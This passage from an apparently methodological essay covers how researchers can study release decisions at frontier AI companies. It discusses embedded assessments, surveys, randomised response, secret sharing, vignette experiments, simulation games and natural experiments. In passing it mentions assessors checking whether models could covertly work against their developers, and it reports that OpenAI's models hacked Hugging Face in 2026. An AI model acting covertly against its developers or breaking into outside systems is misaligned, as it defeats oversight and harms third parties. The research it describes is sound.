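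OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, examining the tests it uses to detect problems such as deceptive behaviour by models. They will see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each staff member and will decide whether to grant requests for further access.

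Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if a safety review stopped a model's release, the public would learn nothing about that model from this assessment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

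One of the terms would be worth copying in academic research. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then at least see which evidence was unavailable. METR's pilot gave them much less information.

Critics said that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that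 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

This restriction matters more for research on governance than for testing a model. The company will know who has spoken to Apollo, so it could probably work out who had criticised a release decision, even if the report named nobody. Employees will know this and may keep quiet.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. On this evidence, OpenAI hadn't kept the promise by November, although it might still do so. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

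According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will study alignment and monitoring. None of the four assessments is mainly about how OpenAI approves releases. The assessors may come across evidence about those decisions, but a researcher who wants to know who can delay a launch would need a different agreement.

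### Independence by permission

The best-known criticism of such arrangements comes from research on social media. Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to work with outside academics on studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over their papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission*, published in *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous but concluded that it should not be a model for future collaborations, because Meta had too much influence over what the academics could study and how.

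Wagner's objection applies even if the company doesn't change the report. Outsiders can ask only for records they know exist, and the host knows much more about which records exist. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its news feed algorithm during one of the experiments, which may have made the ordinary feed look better than usual. An honest analysis can mislead if the host behaves differently while researchers are watching. An AI company, for example, could take extra care over its reviews while assessors are present.

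The objection to research by permission is strong when an assessor reports finding nothing wrong, since the company may not have shown them the problem. It is much weaker when the assessor reports something the company would rather have kept quiet. METR's criticism of Anthropic's sabotage report, for example, is no less credible because Anthropic gave METR access. It would be a mistake to dismiss all such research, but a company's willingness to admit assessors doesn't prove that its governance works.

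A legal duty to allow outside audits would make access depend less on a company's goodwill. California's legislature dropped third-party audits from SB 53, but Illinois has an audit law. How much such a law helps depends on whether the company picks its own auditor, whether the auditor can see decision records as well as policies, and how much of the report the public can read. A company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, even when the law requires the audit.

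### How much is inside information worth?

Whether access is worth these restrictions depends partly on how useful the inside information is. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, offers a rough estimate. The median guess of Buck, who drafted the article, is that joining a frontier company would be about as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The median view among the company staff he asked was similar, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

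The estimate is low partly because companies now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Employees also learn only some of their own company's secrets. Buck hears a lot from friends at AI companies, so someone with fewer contacts would gain more from joining. Some delays have also been much longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and kept the advances behind its o1 model secret for ten months.

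The figure is probably far too low for research on governance. Buck was mainly thinking about technical knowledge useful for making AI safe, much of which comes out eventually. A researcher who waits 2.5 months may be able to read a new model's test results, but not the minutes of the meeting that approved its release, which may never become public. Buck does include how organisations work, and how far to trust particular people, among the useful things insiders know. He says this is hard to assess from outside but isn't really secret, so patient interviewing may recover some of it without an access agreement.

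He also expects the value of inside information to change. Competition may reduce it in the near term by forcing companies to release models quickly. But if AI starts to speed up AI research and one company gets well ahead, that company could keep its best models to itself for longer, and outsiders might learn of its decisions too late to reverse them. Researchers who want access then would do well to negotiate it now, while companies still want to impress their rivals.

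## Surveys and sensitive questions

A survey asks many people the same questions, so it can estimate how common something is and compare companies. Interviews do neither well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. That is good evidence that some employees have this fear, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and we can't tell whether most of them share it.

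A survey needs a known population, enough responses and honest answers. Many published surveys lack at least one of these. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by the Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. That figure means little unless we know who counts as an AI worker and how the agency found them. The headline mentions only safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82% could include someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated benchmark score.

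### Who was asked and who answered

For the release question, the population might be everyone who took part in a release decision at a frontier AI company in the past year. Only the companies could list those people, so outsiders usually survey a group they can list themselves. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers collected the email addresses of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022. The invitation said only that the survey was related to AI, which made it less likely that replies would come mainly from people with strong views on AI consciousness. Only 6.2% of recipients took part. As with interviews, a list of authors misses most lawyers and product managers.

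Researchers can't calculate a survey's response rate without a list of the people invited. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 51 practitioners for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They contacted people they knew in the industry and posted the questionnaire on Reddit, Stack Overflow and LinkedIn, so they couldn't know how many people saw it and ignored it. The problem is milder in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Its 10% response rate is an estimate because some participants heard about the survey by means other than email.

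Paying respondents doesn't necessarily prevent low response rates or selection bias. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI tools helped them, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The rate was far higher among METR's own staff and their contacts, and METR acknowledges that selection may have seriously biased the results.

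A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't, but the bias can be large. Suppose a company has 400 relevant employees and 100 answer a survey. Of these, 40 say they have seen a release go ahead before its safety review was finished. If none of the other 300 has seen this, the true share is 10%. If all of them have, it is 85%. The usual confidence interval, about 30% to 50%, leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the 100 were a random sample. Even a moderate difference in response rates can distort the result. If the true share is 20%, and employees who have seen this are twice as likely to answer as those who haven't, the survey result will be about 33%.

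Counting employees can also mislead when the question is about releases. If 60% of staff say that a review delayed a model they worked on, they may all be describing the same large model. To estimate the share of releases that reviews delayed, a researcher should ask each person about a named release and count each release once.

### What experts say companies should do

An early survey of governance experts had a much higher response rate than these. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 (55%) answered. They chose people individually, sent several reminders and mentioned the survey again at a workshop for the same group. They also used one form for opinions and another for names and employers, which made it harder to link an answer to a person.

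Participants rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Nearly everyone (98%) agreed that such companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it. Respondents from AI companies supported the practices more strongly overall than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers had picked people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so this difference may not mean that the industry welcomed stricter governance. A company's sales managers, for example, might have answered differently. Support for risk assessments in principle also doesn't show that companies carry them out, or that an assessment has ever changed a launch.

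For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk. Of the 303 people they approached, 76 (25%) answered. They also published the make-up of both the people approached and those who answered as percentages, which can be converted into numbers of people to show which kinds of people did not answer.

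| Sector | Approached | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Non-profits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Other | 34 | 9 | 26% |

Six people can't represent the industry, whose staff are most likely to know which measures are hard to put into practice. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that their 2026 survey under-represented industry researchers relative to their influence.

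In the 2024 survey, 70% to 86% of the experts, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that assessments before deployment would be effective. But Uuk and colleagues had told them to imagine that every measure was required by law, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing measures, but they exclude decoupling. Several experts raised this problem in their comments, warning that a company's internal assessors might be biased in favour of deployment.

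### Asking the staff

Companies can survey their own employees much more easily than outsiders. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude, recruiting them through internal channels and direct outreach. xAI's safety framework mentions surveying employees about future developments in AI, such as capability gains, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company some credit for this under risk culture. Neither survey covers whether executives listen to safety reviewers.

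Staff surveys can become evidence in a company's safety case. Anthropic used one to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one respondent did not directly answer whether the model could probably do that job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The staff survey Anthropic published with the model had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR's own survey report. One missing answer is therefore more than 5% of the evidence, so readers need to know about it.

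AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, has developed a survey with Coventry University that deals more directly with internal governance. It asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI says it will publish a report but won't rank the companies, so employees have less reason to make their employer look good. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works.

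This anonymity makes the results harder to check. Someone who has never worked at an AI company could fill in the survey, so AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for inconsistent responses. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but when explaining these checks it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, but a nervous employee could reasonably decide not to continue. A researcher could instead give each verified employee a random single-use code and keep no record of who received which. The researcher could then calculate a response rate without knowing who gave which answers.

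Employees have some reason to be nervous. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official reporting channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the whistleblowing procedure. Companies can also object to the research itself. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter after it asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

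Comparing companies requires more people than most surveys recruit. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) received responses from 140 people in industry but could report results for only three employers without endangering anonymity: Google DeepMind with 67 respondents, Google with 42 and Apple with 30. Google DeepMind's results were slightly better than other employers', but the difference was not statistically significant. Even larger groups can be too small to show a statistically significant difference. If 30 of 100 respondents at one company and 20 of 100 at another had seen a review skipped, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

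Honest respondents can also be wrong, especially about what would have happened otherwise. When METR asked how much AI had increased the value of people's work, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording, but when it asked about speed, the median was 3 times. In an earlier METR study that also timed the work, participants overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average. "Would the model have come out sooner without the review?" is the same kind of question, which is another reason to ask for dates instead.

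### Randomised response

Some people won't answer a sensitive question honestly, however carefully the researcher protects the data. To address this, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a technique called randomised response in 1965. Chance decides which question each person answers, so the researcher can't tell what any one person's "yes" means.

Suppose the sensitive statement is "I have seen a release go ahead before its safety review was finished". Each respondent privately rolls a ten-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 7 they say whether the statement is true. On 8, 9 or 10 they say whether its opposite is true: "I have never seen a release go ahead before its safety review was finished". The researcher sees only the "yes" or "no". Even someone who subpoenaed the answers couldn't tell which statement a given person had responded to.

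The researcher can still estimate the total because the odds are known. If *p* is the probability of answering the sensitive statement and π is the share of people for whom it is true, then:

share of yes answers = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Rearranging this gives:

π = (share of yes answers − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With 200 respondents, *p* = 0.7 and 38% answering yes:

π = (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 20%

This method makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the yes share is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or 3.4 points, and dividing by 0.40 gives a standard error of 8.6 points for the estimate. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3% to 37%. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 2.8 points, so the researcher would need more than nine times as many people to match that precision.

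A higher *p* gives a better estimate but less protection. The table assumes 200 respondents and a true share of 20%.

| Probability of answering the sensitive statement | Standard error | Chance that someone who answers yes has seen an early release |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 2.8 points | 100% |
| 90% | 3.9 points | 69% |
| 80% | 5.5 points | 50% |
| 70% | 8.6 points | 37% |
| 60% | 17.5 points | 27% |

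This rules out small teams. If all 20 members of a safety team take part, there is no sampling error, but with *p* = 0.7 the dice alone produce a standard error of about 26 points. If only five of the 20 said yes, the estimate would be minus 12.5%. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied was even harder to survey anonymously, because there were only eight participants and a researcher knew them all. The researchers told participants that complete anonymity was impossible, and promised to report only combined answers and not to share individual ones with the employer. Such a warning and promises are probably the best available option in a team that small.

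Randomised response also depends on people following the instructions. A cautious employee who doesn't trust the dice may answer "no" whatever they roll. If 10% of respondents did this in the example, the yes share would fall from 38% to about 34%, and the estimate would drop from 20% to 10.5%.

### List experiments and the evidence on both techniques

A list experiment hides the sensitive statement among harmless ones. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four ordinary statements, such as "I have worked on a weekend before a launch", and the other sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Both groups say how many of the statements are true for them, but not which. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the sensitive statement is true for an estimated 20% of respondents.

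Respondents find this easier than rolling dice, but the estimate is even less precise. With 100 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the standard error is about 14 percentage points. A person for whom all five statements are true has no protection, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

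Researchers can check whether these techniques produce honest answers only if they already know the truth. In a study published in 2000, Peter van der Heijden and colleagues surveyed people in the Netherlands whom the authorities had caught committing benefit fraud. No more than a quarter admitted it when asked directly. Over 40% did so under randomised response, though more than half still appeared to deny it.

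Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested survey methods against the official result of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on abortion. When asked directly, too few people said they had voted against the anti-abortion measure. List experiments and randomised response both came closer to the official result, and randomised response came closest.

Other tests have been less encouraging. In a study published in 2018, Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann had thousands of online workers play dice games in which the researchers could detect cheating, then asked whether they had cheated. Several versions of randomised response did no better than a direct question. List experiments can also pick up careless answers. John Ahlquist, Kenneth Mayer and Simon Jackman used them to estimate how many Americans had impersonated another voter and how many had been abducted by aliens, and the two figures were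 nearly the same.

In 2020, Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly typically distorted answers to direct questions by less than ten percentage points. With distortion that small, indirect techniques are poorly suited to small samples. In the example with 200 people, randomised response gives a more accurate estimate than a direct question only if dishonesty would lower the direct estimate by more than about eight points. If the true share is 20%, roughly two in five of the people with something to disclose would have to hide it. Employees who fear for their jobs and equity might well do so, but no validation study has tested this at a frontier AI company. For most staff surveys, a direct question with credible anonymity is probably the better choice.

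### Adding up figures that nobody will reveal

Companies have sensitive answers too. A company might not want to reveal how many releases its reviewers have delayed, because competitors could learn about its problems and plans. But it might agree to publish an industry total if nobody could work out the company's figure. Additive secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, makes this possible.

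Suppose three companies have delayed 4, 0 and 7 releases. They add modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 204 becomes 4. Each company splits its figure into three shares. It picks the first two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Real figure |
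|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 61 | 82 | 61 | 4 |
| Company B | 15 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| Company C | 90 | 33 | 84 | 7 |
| Column sum, modulo 100 | 66 | 55 | 90 | 11 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums, 66, 55 and 90, add up to 211, which is 11 modulo 100, the correct total. Company B has seen only the 82 from company A, and that number would have been equally likely whether A had delayed no releases or 40. The method works as long as the true total is below 100, and the companies can use a larger modulus if the total could reach 100.

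If the companies repeated the procedure for the number of models they had reviewed, researchers could calculate how often reviews delay releases. The companies could also repeat it for the number of models that a review stopped completely.

However, two companies that collude can learn the third's figure. If A and B tell each other that they reported 4 and 0, they can subtract these from the total and find that C reported 7. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and all the other figures can do the subtraction. Adding participants helps, since every company but one would then have to collude. If A and B had disclosed their delays in the press, everybody could calculate C's.

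False inputs also pass unnoticed. If company A enters 0 instead of 4, the total becomes 7. A company could underreport delays to hide its problems, or overreport them to make the industry's reviews look strict. An outside assessor with access to the company's records could confirm the secret figure before the company splits it, but the assessor would then know it.

Employers in Boston have used this approach for a similarly awkward subject. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the city's gender pay gap, but employers were reluctant to hand over their payroll data. Computer scientists at Boston University built a web tool that split each employer's figures into random-looking parts, so that neither the university nor the council could read them on its own. In 2016, 69 employers submitted figures covering more than 112,000 employees. The combined data showed that women earned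 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

The employers all used the same job categories, so their figures could be added together. AI companies would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a delayed release. Otherwise, one company might count a two-day delay while another counted only delays of a month, and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

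## Experiments, simulations and natural experiments

An experiment can show whether a safety review causes a delay, which surveys and interviews can only suggest. The researcher randomly chooses who works under a rule and who doesn't, and compares the results. Frontier AI companies are too few, and have too much at stake, for random assignment to be practical. Researchers therefore run experiments on individuals, watch people play the role of companies in games, or look for laws that bind some companies and not others.

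### What random assignment establishes

If companies with strict reviews release their models later than others, the reason may be cautious founders or patient investors rather than the reviews. If a lottery decides which companies use strict reviews, the cautious companies won't systematically end up in one group. The groups will still differ by chance, but the researcher can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

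With few companies, luck can produce almost anything. Suppose six companies agree to a trial, and a lottery gives three of them a new rule that lets reviewers postpone a launch. A year later, those three have the three longest delays. If the rule made no difference, each company would have had the same delay whichever group it was in, so only the draw could have produced this pattern. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six. One of them puts the three longest delays under the new rule and another puts the three shortest there, which would be equally striking. The chance of a result this extreme is therefore:

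2 / 20 = 0.10

This is the lowest two-sided permutation p-value possible with six companies, even if the rule delays every launch by a year. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| Companies, split evenly | Ways to assign them | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |

Eight companies would be just enough, but only if every company under the new rule had a longer delay than every company without it. Even one small exception would raise the p-value to at least 4/70, or 0.057.

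Companies also react to each other. If the rule delays one company's model by two weeks, a competitor may launch a week early to win its customers. The gap between their launch dates would then grow by three weeks, although the rule delayed the first company by only two. And few chief executives would let a researcher decide at random who can stop their main product.

Randomising within one company is more realistic. A company that releases many small updates could randomly choose which ones get a second reviewer, and record whether the safeguards changed. Every update would still get the normal review, so the experiment wouldn't require releasing a risky model unchecked. But reviewers might use what they learned from one update when reviewing the next, and the results might not apply to a flagship model.

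### Asking individuals to decide

Individuals are much easier to recruit than companies. In a vignette experiment, participants read about an invented situation and say what they would do, and the researcher randomly varies one detail. For the release question, participants could imagine that they run a company whose new model has failed a safety test a week before its launch. Half would read that the reviewers' advice is optional, and the other half that anyone who ignores it must explain the decision to the board in writing. Everyone would then choose whether to release, restrict or delay the model.

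Because the company is fictional, employees can answer without revealing anything confidential. By contrast, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, acknowledges that non-disclosure agreements probably kept some respondents from fully describing their experiences.

Suppose the researcher expects 50% of participants to delay the launch when the advice is optional, and 70% when they have to justify ignoring it. The study should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

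(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04 ≈ 90 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 60% would require about 385 people per group. If the 51 governance experts who answered Schuett and colleagues' survey were split into two groups, the study would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the 20-point rise. The observed difference would have to be at least about 27 points to be significant, so any significant result would probably exaggerate the effect.

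Researchers should do this calculation in advance and publish it with their planned analysis, a practice known as preregistration. *The As-If Machine* (2026) is a recent example. It tests ways of making distant policy risks feel closer, using participants from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. The researchers aimed for 300 people per group, enough for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, and labelled their unplanned analyses as exploratory. Recruiting that many people is relatively easy on Prolific, but fewer than 300 people in the world may have taken part in deciding whether to release a frontier AI model.

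The main weakness of vignettes is that participants don't risk losing a customer or angering a colleague when they delay a fictional model, so they probably overstate their caution. If both groups overstate it equally, the difference between them may still be informative, even though the percentages are not. But if 95% of participants would delay the model under either rule, researchers can't tell which rule is stricter.

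### Two earlier experiments

Two experiments from before ChatGPT show the difference between asking engineers what they would do and observing what they do.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, studied 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. A random half read that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

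The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any vignette, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the vignette on the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first answer, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −6 to +31 percentage points. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a detailed code with a vague one.

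One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write such software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

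Findings about codes of ethics don't show that safety frameworks fail, because a framework can give someone the authority to stop a launch, whereas a code relies on individuals to think differently.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, observed behaviour directly. They had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers attended a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each program predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, producing 8.2 million predictions.

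| What the engineers received | Main result |
|---|---|
| Data with realistic gaps in who it covered | The baseline for comparison |
| Data without those gaps | Much less biased predictions |
| Data with gaps, and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they were less erratic |
| Data with gaps, the reminder, and a plain-language guide to correcting the problem | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it |

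On average, the engineers who received the guide produced worse programs than those who received only the reminder. A survey asking whether the guide was helpful could easily have missed this. The researchers also randomly varied the engineers' incentives. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data.

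Only some of these comparisons were randomised. Cowgill and colleagues randomly chose who received the guide, but the engineers who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with. The study's outcome was also unusually easy to measure, whereas a release decision has no correct answer that researchers can look up afterwards.

### Experiments with AI practitioners since 2025

Controlled experiments with AI practitioners are still rare, but researchers have recently found ways to study people's real projects and teams.

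*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) was advertised to participants as a study of machine learning evaluation in general, because people who don't care about responsible AI rarely volunteer for studies of it. The researchers used a screening survey, which asked how useful people found various kinds of evaluation, to look for those who gave responsible AI a low priority. The survey received 291 responses, and the final 29 participants varied in their interest in responsible AI.

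Participants looked for possible harms in their own projects, using part of a Microsoft assessment form. They did one task without help and another with two AI-written stories about people the product might harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either ordinary stories or ones that the researchers' software had made more concrete, severe and surprising. They concluded that the more striking stories engaged practitioners better.

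That comparison is randomised, but each group had only about 15 people. The comparison between having stories and having none is weaker because everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second task. Two months later, the researchers asked participants whether they had changed anything in their projects, which is closer to the release question than counting the harms they listed.

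*AI LEGO* (2025) comes closer to a review. An AI developer drafted a plan for a product, and then a product manager and a designer separately looked for harms it might cause. Each team did this with three tools, one of which was an ordinary Google document. Since every team used every tool, a very talented team couldn't make one tool look better than the others, which meant the researchers needed fewer people. But the task ended once the reviewers had found the harms, before anyone had to decide whether to release the product. A longer version could send the reviewers' findings to someone playing an executive with a deadline.

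Large surveys of AI researchers can also include experiments. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers, giving respondents one of two versions of a forecasting question, and found no significant difference between the forecasts. A survey that size could test two versions of a vignette about a release decision, with 80% power to detect a rise from 50% to about 62%. But most of the respondents would never have made such a decision.

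### Games in which people play companies

In a simulation game, unlike in a vignette, other players respond to each person's answer. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

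Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort between different AI technologies. The teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

In the games, the companies usually ended up racing. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. This resembles decoupling, and researchers could check whether the safety work a real company describes to regulators has the staff and computing power to match. In almost every game, at least one team also championed safety, sometimes starting partway through.

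These observations are useful for generating hypotheses, but not for estimating how often real companies behave this way. The game is designed to create conditions similar to a race. A company team that uses one of its two policy actions on safety has only one left for everything else, while a real company can hire more people to do both. Players also have no staff who might resign and no customers who might sue. Their decisions partly reflect what they think AI executives are like.

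Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the three facilitators helped to design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence depends on memory. Each facilitator first listed their insights alone, and a colleague who had not run any games organised their reflections. That was sensible, but the facilitators had been discussing their observations with each other for years. Only four of the games were for groups from AI companies, and most players already knew more about AI than the public did.

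RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises in which participants respond to an AI crisis. Girven, who works on them, reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 sessions of about two hours each, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one series, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts took part in ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. In an earlier report in the same series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that someone playing the US National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

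Repeating a scenario with different people helps show which reactions are common and which depend on who takes part. But these exercises are mainly about how a government should respond, so they reveal less than Intelligence Rising about how a company might decide to release a model. Girven says the aim is to improve preparedness rather than to make predictions.

Researchers could turn a game into an experiment by changing one rule at random. For instance, each company's safety team could have a veto over releases in half the games, and observers who didn't know the hypothesis could record how often a company released a dangerous system. The players in a game influence each other, so each game would count as only one observation. Detecting a change from 50% to 70% would therefore take about 180 games, or about 16 years at the pace of those 43 games. The result would still only show how a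 veto affects people playing this game.

Language models could play thousands of games in a few days. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had them play leaders in nuclear crises and found that the models behaved in systematically different ways. The paper suggests that such simulations could be a powerful tool once researchers know how models do and don't imitate human strategic reasoning. Until then, a large simulation would give a precise estimate of how particular models behave, which may differ greatly from how executives behave. Simulations could still be a cheap way to find confusing rules before people play.

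### Laws and sudden changes as experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control changes the rules for some companies and not others, and the researcher studies real decisions made by real companies. For example, a law might bind some companies a year before the rest, or apply only to those above a certain size.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. For example, if a law required some companies to review each model before release, researchers could measure the average time between a model's first safety results and its release.

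| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the law binds | 20 days | 35 days | +15 |
| Other companies | 18 days | 25 days | +7 |

The other companies also slowed down, perhaps because models had become harder to test. Subtracting their change leaves an estimated effect of eight days.

This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, the average time would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The groups don't need to start at the same level. Researchers can check whether the averages changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but nobody can observe what the first group would have done without the law, and that is hard to guess in an industry that changes this quickly.

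The estimate can also be wrong if companies change their behaviour before the law takes effect. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, so companies had time to prepare. Deng and colleagues want policymakers to make use of companies' tendency to build up their responsible AI work when they expect regulation. If companies in the example had already increased their reviews from 14 to 20 days in anticipation of the law, its full effect would be 14 days, not eight. Using an earlier starting date helps, but it also leaves more time for other things to change.

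Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of an industry-wide shock only if the shock affects both groups equally, and often it doesn't. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, large companies with similar models probably had more reason to tighten their reviews than small ones did. If a law bound only the large companies, researchers might credit it with a change that the hack had caused. Companies the law doesn't cover may also copy the new reviews, which would make the law's effect look too small.

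Researchers can misjudge a law's effect if they look only at the models a company releases. Suppose a company would have released three models after reviews of 10, 20 and 60 days, an average of 30. A new law leads it to cancel the third model, which is the riskiest. The average for the released models falls to 15 days, so the law appears to have made reviews faster, even though neither of the remaining reviews got shorter. Researchers would therefore need to count cancelled models too. Publication requirements can also make a law's effect harder to measure, because a company that starts publishing its reviews may have been doing them all along.

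Researchers can also compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. SB 53's strictest requirements, for example, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In principle, companies just above and just below that line should be similar, so a sharp difference in their reviews would probably be due to the law. The method works well when thousands of people or firms are near the threshold, but very few AI developers are near this one, and OpenAI and Anthropic are far above it. The companies near the line may also grow past it within months.

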